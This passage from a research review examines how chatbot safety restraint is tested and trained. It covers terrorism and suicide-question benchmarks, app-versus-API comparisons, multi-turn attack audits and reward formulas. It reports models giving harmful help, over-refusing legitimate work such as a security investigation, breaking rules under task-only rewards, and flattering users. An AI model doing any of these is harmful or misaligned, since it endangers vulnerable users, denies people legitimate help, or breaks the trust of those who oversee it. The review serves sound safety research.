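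The success rate per test is also a poor guide to how often a product fails per request. After the tests, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model. As an illustration, if a model refused 99% of harmful requests and each request were an independent try, someone who made 325 requests would have a 96% chance of getting at least one answer. This calculation leaves out that a usable plan needs more than one answer, which makes the attacker's task harder, and that an attacker can learn from each refusal, which makes it easier.

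OpenAI replayed the investigators' old requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this. The replay is an easier test to pass than the original investigation because it sends the same requests however the model answers, whereas the investigators could learn from ChatGPT's refusals and change their approach.

GAO's Kevin Walsh said the results were evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, and four tests can support that claim. It also matters that a determined person can get help at all if a single success could kill many people. But the tests don't measure how often an ordinary angry user would get help, which could be one attempt in two or one in ten thousand. A policy that depends on how many people get such help needs an estimate of that rate.

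### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism ran a test large enough to estimate rates. For the edition published on 9 October 2026, it tested 162 models with 627 questions that a terrorist planning an attack might ask, then ranked 134 of the models. The figures vary widely depending on what the researchers counted. Those given below come from ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) and Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026).

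| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that standard models answered when the user stated a terrorist purpose | 1.9% on average |
| Requests that standard models answered when the user claimed a legitimate purpose | 16.9% on average |
| Ranked models that gave at least one complete and particularly dangerous answer | 81 of 134 (60%) |
| Ranked models that gave at least one complete or useful answer | 132 of 134 (99%) |

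The two lower rows count models, and one bad answer is enough for a model to be counted. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker may need only one answer. But adding questions to such a test makes more models fail, even if none of them gets worse. The headline of UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models* is accurate, but readers could easily think it means that models gave dangerous responses 99% of the time.

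The averages can also make the weaker models look safer than they are. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that 24 models gave a complete answer even to a user who claimed to be a terrorist intending mass harm. Only two models passed, both from Anthropic.

The 16.9% rate is about nine times the 1.9% rate. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, said that a model which refuses a declared terrorist but answers a self-described researcher has merely learned to be "polite". He has a point, because a model can't check who is asking and a real attacker has good reason to lie. But some people ask such questions for legitimate purposes, and a stated wish to kill makes harm far more likely, so a model that ignored it would be worse. The models in the test relied heavily on the stated purpose, probably too heavily for the most dangerous subjects.

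An earlier edition, from July 2026, found the same pattern at higher rates. Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, reports that around a third of responses from 27 models gave an attacker usable help. Changing only the stated purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. In 15% of the 2,339 graded responses, the model refused at first and then supplied the content anyway, as some models did in the crisis tests. The October edition tested a much larger set of models, so its lower rates don't show that models improved.

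Most chatbots helped the boys in CCDH's test more than half the time, while standard models helped self-declared terrorists with about one in 53 requests. Some of the difference must come from scoring, since CCDH counted maps as help. Another likely reason is that the boys revealed their state of mind over several messages, then asked questions that could seem ordinary on their own. Models also did poorly in the crisis tests when the danger was unstated. Both the objective view and the developmental view predict this weakness, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

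Models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed did far worse. The 13 such models in the October test answered between 87% and 92% of the questions on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them.

These percentages don't measure how many attacks chatbots make possible. Tech Against Terrorism says its benchmark tests whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". The organization found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using any of the models except one extremist chatbot.

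The score measures how consistently a model refuses, so a model that also refuses legitimate requests can score well. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave CBS News an example of the problems such refusals can cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company asked advanced closed models to help investigate. The models misidentified the investigation as an attack and refused, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

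## Does the restraint belong to the model or to the product around it?

CCDH tested finished products, while Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent their messages through the API, which lacks many of an app's safeguards. If those safeguards account for much of the restraint, a good result in an app is weak evidence about what the model itself has learned.

### The same questions through the app and the API

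*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared chatbots' replies in the consumer app with their replies through the API. Cantor, Huang and colleagues reused McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide, which fall into five risk classes. In March 2026 they put each question to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 100 times through the web version of the app and 100 times through the API. GPT-4o mini then labelled each of the 30,000 replies as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, and as not direct otherwise. The labels matched those of human raters for 96.3% of a sample of 300 replies.

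For the six very-high-risk questions, 743 of 3,000 API replies were direct (24.8%), against 138 of 3,000 in the apps (4.6%). For the five high-risk questions, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. Adding up the counts for each question gives the following rates by model:

| Model | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
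| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |

Claude, which had refused most often in CCDH's violence test, gave more direct replies to very-high-risk questions through the API than any other model tested, but none in its app. Common Sense Media (2026) also tested Claude's consumer products and found that they offered crisis resources and held firm when users pushed back.

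An app can be less restrained than the API. Gemini was the only model that gave direct replies more often in its app than through the API overall (76.7% against 71.0%), mainly because of the high-risk questions. The researchers concluded that Google's default API filter did not explain the difference. ChatGPT's app gave 35 direct replies to the very-high-risk questions, compared with one through the API.

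The models have some restraint of their own, but it depends on how the question is worded. Three of the six very-high-risk questions asked outright how someone could make sure that a suicide attempt succeeded, and no model answered any of them directly in 1,500 API tries. The other three asked for facts about the lethality of particular methods, and all 743 direct API replies to very-high-risk questions were answers to these. The apps cut the rate of direct answers to the factual questions from 50% to 9%.

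### Why a direct answer is not always a failure

The labels record whether a chatbot answered the question, and some of the questions deserve an answer. If someone writes that they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a reply with a helpline number counts as direct. A reply that says "I cannot help with requests related to self-harm" and then points to a list of resources counts as not direct, although most people would think it worse.

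Four of the 30 questions ask for help, for the user or for a friend. The models answered these directly 1,994 times out of 2,000 through the API and 1,715 times in the apps, and Grok accounts for almost all of the difference. Its app never directly answered either of the two questions asking what to do about suicidal thoughts, while its API always did. Counting only direct replies would make the Grok app look more restrained than the API.

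Direct answers to risky questions are also not all equally harmful. A public health student, for example, might ask which type of firearm has the highest rate of completed suicide, one of the high-risk questions. About two-thirds of the direct replies to high-risk and very-high-risk questions included a referral to crisis resources or a professional, slightly more often in the apps than through the API. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how dangerous each answer was, but they treat questions about the lethality of suicide methods as the main safety concern. The models answered those questions directly 47.7% of the time through the API and 23.9% of the time in the apps.

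### What the comparison can and cannot prove

The gap for Claude is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. In the API, the researchers used a named version of each model with no system prompt. In the apps, the companies chose the settings and could change them without notice. Anthropic and xAI publish their apps' system prompts, but OpenAI and Meta do not.

Anthropic describes two additions to Claude's app that are relevant to conversations about suicide. The system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations, and a classifier can trigger a banner with crisis resources. The banner doesn't change the reply, so it can't explain why direct replies disappeared. The system prompt is a more likely cause, though the study didn't isolate it. In another post, Anthropic says it can also automatically add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a possible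 attempt to generate spam or malware.

These differences also matter outside the apps. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a character in a video game built on the API. If the developer added no safeguards, the character would respond much as the API does. The researchers expect products with their own system prompts to fall somewhere between the API and app rates.

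### Three layers and four products

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) describe three layers where a company can add safety. The first is the model, including any restraint training has given it. The second is what they call the developer system, which developers reach through the API and which may include light filters. The third is the consumer system, which is the app with its system prompt, extra filters, age checks and memory of past conversations. Even the API doesn't give outsiders the bare model. Google's Gemini API, for instance, runs a child-safety classifier.

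The researchers, from McGill University in Canada, tested four products in May and June 2026. They used one language model as the attacker. It opened each conversation, in English or French, with a harmless topic and steered towards one of ten harmful goals over up to 20 turns. The goals included incitement to violence, self-harm content aimed at teenagers and help with making fake intimate images. Another model scored the replies, and an attack counted as successful when a reply was both convincing and specific. Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded (35%). Each figure below covers 60 attacks.

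| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Claude and Meta AI did almost equally well in their apps, but for different reasons. Claude's model refused nearly everything through the API, so the app could add little. Meta AI relied on a classifier that blocked 87% of conversations, usually at the harmless opening message, and often locked the account for 24 hours. Blocking a conversation before any danger has appeared isn't restraint in the sense used here. The audit didn't score over-refusal, so this didn't lower Meta AI's score.

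Steel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's guardrails from the effect of the model in the drop from 62% to 38%. The audit's free account usually got a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and occasionally the flagship GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. Cantor and colleagues' comparison could have the same problem, since they also had to accept whatever models the apps served.

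Neither of the models behind the APIs was the more restrained in both studies. GPT-5.3 directly answered only one of 600 very-high-risk suicide questions but gave way in 62% of the McGill attacks. Claude answered almost half of the suicide questions and gave way in 2% of the attacks. The studies used different Claude versions (Sonnet 4.6 in one, Haiku 4.5 in the other), which may explain some of the difference. The requests also differed. ChatGPT's API gave way in all 12 attacks involving intimate images or the bullying of children, neither of which Cantor and colleagues tested. Claude may answer an isolated question of fact and still recognise a conversation that is building towards harm.

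### A purpose-built system in tests and in real use

Test questions may also differ from what people in distress write. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) compared the two for Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and the others work at Northwestern University and New York University.

On test prompts written by CCDH, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of those about suicide and self-harm, 8.4% of those about eating disorders and 9.9% of those about substance use. For the same topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers accessed through the API, gave harmful replies to 29%, 54% and 45%. When the user added that the information was for a presentation, Ash's rate for suicide and self-harm rose to 10%. On two other test sets, nearly every reply passed, so the results did not separate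 the models.

Ash also answered the 30 suicide questions directly 11.27% of the time. The abstract gives this figure as the top of a range for "enabling or harmful content", which is misleading because, by the paper's breakdown, only one of about 338 direct replies was to a question in the two highest risk classes. Ash gave direct replies only about 5% of the time, against 100% for the GPT-5 models, to even the safest questions, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Its low overall rate therefore partly reflects over-refusal.

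The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 with users who had agreed to share their data. A language model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the other 344. They found a real risk in 80, and Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The three conversations without crisis resources, all about self-injury, were 0.015% of the full sample and 0.38% of those flagged.

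Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher on test prompts than in real use. They may be right, but their comparison changed three things at once. The messages differed, as intended. The tests also ran the conversational model alone, while the audit of real use covered the whole system, including its classifier. The definition of failure changed too, from giving a direct or harmful answer in the tests to leaving out crisis resources in the audit. Under the audit's definition, a response that gave a helpline alongside dangerous advice, as in the Wroclaw test, would have passed. In the McGill audit, 3 of the 49 self-harm conversations that mentioned a crisis resource still ended in a successful attack.

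The denominators also make the system look better than it is. Most of the 20,000 conversations probably had nothing to do with self-harm, and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged ones. The psychologists never saw conversations that the flagging model missed, so the researchers rightly call their rate a lower bound.

Still, the audit shows how a model and its safeguards can make up for each other's failures. In Ash, the model caught most of what the classifier missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was. The classifier missed the later messages that used only the code, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. In Claude's app, the additions around the model seem to have stopped answers that the model would have given.

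### Where an instruction sits and how specific it is

Keeping the model fixed and changing only the instructions around it is a cleaner way to measure the effect of such additions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this in an experiment on cheating, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, and higher reports earned them more money. Cheating for a few cents isn't a serious harm, so the experiment doesn't fully test restraint, but it does show how much a line of text can change what a model will do.

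The researchers selected 55 instructions whose writers said they wanted the agent to cheat as much as possible. With no safeguard, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The researchers then added one of three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
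- an explicit ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's own instructions, which made six combinations.

GPT-4 usually stopped cheating under all six. The other three models usually stopped only under the explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions. In a second task, people could have the agent under-report their income to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models cheated less to begin with, complying with roughly 60% of such requests, and the same ban in the same place again worked best. The specific reminder had no detectable effect in the system prompt.

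This is awkward for companies because a general rule in the system prompt is by far the easiest safeguard to write. The most effective safeguard would require a company to anticipate each kind of misconduct and attach a ban to the user's message, which Köbis and colleagues consider hard to scale. All four models are now old, and a newer model may follow its system prompt more closely, as Claude's app results suggest.

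GPT-4 and GPT-4o also responded very differently to identical messages. How well a system prompt works therefore depends partly on how the model was trained to treat it, so the restraint a system prompt produces belongs partly to the model.

### What a failure rate is a rate of

Even when the same model is tested with no system prompt, the failure rate depends heavily on the kind of test. In Anthropic's tests of this kind on suicide and self-harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.3% of single messages with a clear risk, but in 22% of longer scenarios. In a harder test, Anthropic had it continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and it failed to respond appropriately 27% of the time. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the worse figures.

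The figure for single messages may not conflict with Cantor and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.6, also without a system prompt, answered almost half of the very-high-risk questions, because the two may cover different kinds of question. Anthropic's clear-risk messages include requests for self-harm methods from users in crisis, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every question that asked outright how to make an attempt succeed. A factual question about lethality could easily fall into Anthropic's separate category of ambiguous requests, for which it gives no rate.

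Rates also go out of date quickly. Google released a new Gemini model during the McGill audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated their API attacks on it. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT handles delusional and conspiratorial thinking in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They found large differences between the API and the chat interface, and the behaviour of the same API endpoint reversed completely between tests two months apart.

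Repeating a test on the same product can also change the result, so one safe reply is weak evidence that the product is safe. In 27% of cases in the McGill audit, repeated attacks with the same goal, language and route differed in whether they succeeded. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time.

A measured failure rate describes one version of a system, accessed in one way at one time, on a particular set of messages and under a particular definition of failure. Someone deciding whether a teenager should use an app needs the app's rate, whether the restraint comes from the model or from the product around it. That rate is much less useful for deciding whether restraint is trained or developed, because a classifier that blocks a message doesn't change the model. API results are more useful for that question, but comparing two companies' APIs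 still mixes up differences in data, size and training. To learn what training contributes, researchers need models that differ only in how they were trained.

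## How do training objectives teach a model to hold back?

A few research teams have trained models that differ only in their safety training, or only in the reward. Their results are easier to judge with some knowledge of the mathematics of preference training, which shows what a reward can and cannot change in a model's behaviour.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training usually has three steps. Raters first compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The standard method, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out, assumes that every reply has a numerical reward and that the gap between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

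probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of one point makes it 73%, and a gap of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every reply's reward would not change the probabilities.

In the last step, reinforcement learning pushes up the average reward that the assistant's replies earn from this model. Taken too far, this tends to ruin the assistant, because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from, and the assistant can drift towards strange replies that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the quantity to maximise as:

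average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the replies that the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) prints beside it:

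new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the top line over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. A real model has too many possible replies for anyone to calculate Z, so training can only approximate the solution. Direct preference optimisation avoids this problem by using the formula in reverse. Any change in a model's probabilities implies a set of rewards, and Z cancels out when two replies to the same message are compared. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains that developers can then fit the assistant to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

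### A worked example

Suppose a user wants approval for a harmful plan, such as secretly stopping psychiatric medication. The starting model endorses the plan 60% of the time, sets a limit and helps 30% of the time, and refuses flatly 10% of the time. Raters like approval, so these replies earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by 7.39, 2.72 and 1, giving 4.43, 0.82 and 0.10. Dividing each result by their total, 5.35, gives the new probabilities, and the probability of endorsement rises from 60% to 83%.

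Now suppose the developers subtract 4 points from endorsement because it is harmful, which leaves it with a reward of −2. Its starting probability of 0.6 is then multiplied by 0.135, and its share falls to 8%.

| Reply | Starting model | Trained on approval | Trained on approval with a harm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the plan | 60% | 83% | 8% |
| Set a limit and help | 30% | 15% | 82% |
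| Refuse flatly | 10% | 2% | 10% |

No finite penalty can bring endorsement to zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. Each extra point divides the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, so reducing endorsement to one reply in a thousand would take a penalty of roughly 8.5. Lowering β also helps. At 0.5, the original penalty of 4 leaves endorsement at about 0.5%, but training can then move the model further toward whatever else the reward model overrates.

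Flat refusals rose from 2% to 10% between the last two columns, although their reward stayed the same. When endorsement became less likely, the other two replies became more likely, in proportion to their earlier probabilities. Some extra refusals can therefore be a by-product of punishing harm.

The penalty works only where the reward model applies it. If the reward model doesn't detect that the girl in Clark's study means suicide by "eternity", endorsement keeps its reward of 2, and training makes that reply more common. The formula treats each message separately, but in real training, what a model learns from one message also affects its replies to others.

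### From human ratings to written policies

Approval and safety can conflict, so developers need a separate signal for safety. In the line of work that Yuan and colleagues trace, that signal first came from people. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they had trained an assistant on human judgements of harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Such judgements are expensive to collect, and a comparison records which reply was preferred but not why.

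In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises replies against written principles and makes many of the judgements that people used to make. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, developed for GPT-4, split a safety policy into separate clauses and give feedback on each. Safe RLHF scores harm separately from helpfulness and sets a limit on it.

OpenAI then trained models to reason about the policy. In deliberative alignment, the method behind o1 and o3, developers add the relevant policy to a prompt, tell a model to consult it, and record the reasoning and answer. A second model that can see the policy discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt. The trained model has to recall the policy from training, which is how o3 could cite a policy it hadn't been given when it refused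 the blunter pyrogen prompt.

Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment teach a model about harm more through written principles and policies than earlier methods did, and less through the preferences of individual raters. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that safety training often makes models less helpful with harmless prompts as they become safer against malicious ones.

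### The safe-completion reward

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, keeps the structure of deliberative alignment but changes what counts as a good reply. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of full answers, partial answers that stay within the policy, and refusals that give a reason and suggest something else. In one example, a user wants to pay for gum and walk out with a pair of earbuds. The reply declines, mentions that this is illegal, and recommends saving up.

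The reinforcement learning stage uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wellbeing and wider goals in another way, for instance by offering good alternatives. The reward is their product:

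reward = h × s

Invented scores for the pyrogen question illustrate this. Full wiring instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the numbers and helps the user question a supplier might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three.

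Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores is less strict than that. A borderline reply with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety would earn 0.45, well above the bare refusal, so a model can earn more by trading some safety for helpfulness. A refusal with no helpfulness at all would earn zero, the same as dangerous instructions. Refusing earns more than assisting an attacker only because a well-explained refusal counts as somewhat helpful.

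OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score. Under the old rules for illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse if the prompt sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to it. Under the new rules, the decision depends on whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier, so the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a harmful intent, such as "I want to blow up this building", the model should still politely refuse, even when the policy would otherwise allow the information.

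### The comparison with refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained the matched pair of models mentioned earlier, one to refuse and the other to complete safely. Both had a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and the same amount of safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

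Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Another model judged every reply safe or unsafe, rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4, and classified the user's intent from the prompt alone.

| Apparent intent | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
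| Unclear | Better with safe completion | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

In the matched pair, safe completion made replies safer overall only where the user's intent was unclear, and it did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5's 10-point gain over o3 on malicious prompts therefore probably came mostly from something else that changed between the two production models.

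The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is also less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain a whole point just by adding some safety education to its refusals. A flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness rating by definition, while one with safety education gets a 2.

Human reviewers gave verdicts similar to the automatic grades. Three to five of them compared the models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic grades because the reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so they can't simply have been rewarding obedience to it.

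The safe-completion model was trained on different examples in the first stage of safety training and with a different reward in the second, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward alone.

### How bad the remaining failures were

Yuan and colleagues also graded how much harm each unsafe reply could do, on a four-level scale from negligible to high. They did not give this grader the policy either. The safe-completion model's failures were milder than the refusal-trained model's, whatever the user's intent. On malicious prompts, fewer of its failures were highly harmful and more were only slightly harmful. In the human ratings, the safe-completion model's share of replies in the worst category (plainly unsafe) was a third lower.

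The researchers used another 620 prompts to test the models on biology that could help someone make a weapon, though some of the prompts only sounded dangerous. The matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those percentages are shares of failures, so a model could lower them by adding mild failures without reducing severe ones. On the main set of prompts, the researchers checked for this by counting all replies, and severe harm became rarer by that measure too. The biology percentages come from the production models, so other differences between o3 and GPT-5 may account for part of the drop.

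The objective view would predict milder failures from safe-completion training. Refusal training scores a reply by whether the model correctly refused, so it can count a slightly unsafe answer and a very dangerous one as the same mistake. The safe-completion reward falls as the violation gets worse. In the formula, a lower reward means a lower probability, so the worst replies should become the rarest, as they did in the matched pair.

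### Tests by outsiders

The 9,000 prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm, which is the subject of the best-known outside criticism of safe completion. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports CCDH's claim that the new method prevents unsafe replies less well than the old refusals did. The 53% and 43% failure rates mentioned earlier come from CCDH's test, in which GPT-5 answered 63 of 120 prompts harmfully and GPT-4o answered 52 harmfully (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*).

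If the two sets of replies were independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The two models also differ in far more than their safety training. The test therefore can't establish that safe completion caused the extra failures. Its examples are still worrying. According to Futurism, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to someone's parents, but GPT-5 wrote one. When the researchers asked for the most common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to seek help, while GPT-5 listed six methods.

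A list like that is dangerous for a teenager in distress, even though it might pass as a harmless overview under a rule about whether a reply makes wrongdoing materially easier. A rule that works for car theft may fail for self-injury, so a reward for being as helpful as the policy allows depends heavily on the policy being right.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI defined and measured the desired behaviour itself, but such a large drop within two months of GPT-5's release suggests that much of the original weakness came from OpenAI's earlier training objectives.

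*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests safe completion with sets of prompts that keep the task fixed while changing the user's apparent intent. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within a set. They changed their answer after a minor rewording, or gave an abstract answer that was still unsafe. Some did not recognise that a prompt called for limits, and others recognised it but failed to keep to those limits while writing. The same two faults appeared in the conversations about mental health.

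### Later changes to the reward

Several groups have since adjusted the reward. Reinforcement learning for safety usually gives a single score to everything the model writes, including the reasoning before the answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that a model can then learn to avoid thinking about risky subjects at all, and so refuse even when a safe and useful answer exists. The paper proposes scoring the reasoning and the answer separately, with competing rewards. A small model trained this way, SEAR-1.5B, reasoned through risky subjects, still gave safe answers, and refused fewer harmless requests.

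Safety is also only one part of the reward, and other parts can outweigh it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a reward for models that use tools. A judge gives up to 3 points for safe and appropriate conduct, and scores refusing early above backing out late. Correct formatting earns up to 2 points, and turns lose points once they pass 400 tokens. A turn of 1,200 tokens loses 2 points, two-thirds of the maximum for safe conduct. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, new reward terms outweighed an old one, and the updated model flattered users.

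OpenAI still uses safe completion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure for ordinary harmful requests. This counts any reply that the policy doesn't disallow, including a bare refusal. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. It ran the main tests without the safeguards its products add around the model, and added conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI also included its stricter rules for users under 18 in post-training.

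OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attacks designed to extract help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's failure to refuse the other 8.5% is consistent with the formula, in which heavy penalties make a reply rare without ruling it out. The improvement is weak evidence about the effect of rewards because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data.

### How much of restraint the reward explains

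*Shortcuts and Boundaries* isolates the effect of the reward better than any of OpenAI's comparisons. The 2026 study gave a model tasks and rules about which resources it could use, and a program checked whether the model had broken the rules. One copy of the model was rewarded only for completing the task, while another received the same reward minus a fixed penalty if it had broken a rule. Every task could be completed without breaking the rules.

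| Model | Attempts completed safely under restricted permission |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.9% |
| Trained on the task reward alone | 25.0% |
| Trained on the task reward with a penalty | 91.7% |

Both copies were given the rules, so missing information about what was forbidden can't explain the difference between 25.0% and 91.7%. When the permissions expanded, the penalised model used the extra resources within the rules, so it hadn't just become more cautious in general. Its behaviour changed with the rule, much as the definition of restraint requires. The tasks were artificial, though, and exceeding a permission in them harmed nobody.

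Together with the matched pair, this strongly supports the claim that the objective can create or erode restraint. Other factors can matter too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learned partly from a larger "teacher" model responsible for safety. When the developers enlarged the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data and recipe fixed, over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests became slightly worse. The difference must therefore come from what the larger teacher was able to learn, perhaps finer distinctions between dangerous requests and those that only sound dangerous.

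The result depends on the starting model as well as the reward, because the formula multiplies the reward's effect by the starting probability. Suppose the starting model in the worked example had endorsed the harmful plan 10% of the time instead of 60%, set a limit 70% of the time and refused 20% of the time. The same rewards and penalty would then reduce endorsement to about 0.6% instead of 8%. Anything that improves the starting model, including safer text in pretraining, would make the same reward more effective.

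This fits Minai's and Aydin and colleagues' proposals quite well, since they want values to be present before post-training begins. But a better starting point does not by itself amount to a developmental history. In the idealised formula, the order of training makes no difference. If the example model is trained on approval first and the harm penalty second, with each stage penalised for moving away from the model it started with, endorsement ends at 8%. With the stages reversed, it falls to about 3% and then rises to the same 8%. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so order may matter in practice, but if it does, the reward alone can't explain why.

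## What happens to restraint when a model is trained for something else?

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it to hold back, often to make it friendlier or better at a particular job. If restraint depends on the training objective, this later training could weaken it by accident. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI later described in unusual detail.

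### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It thinks the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made this worse, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no test that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown.

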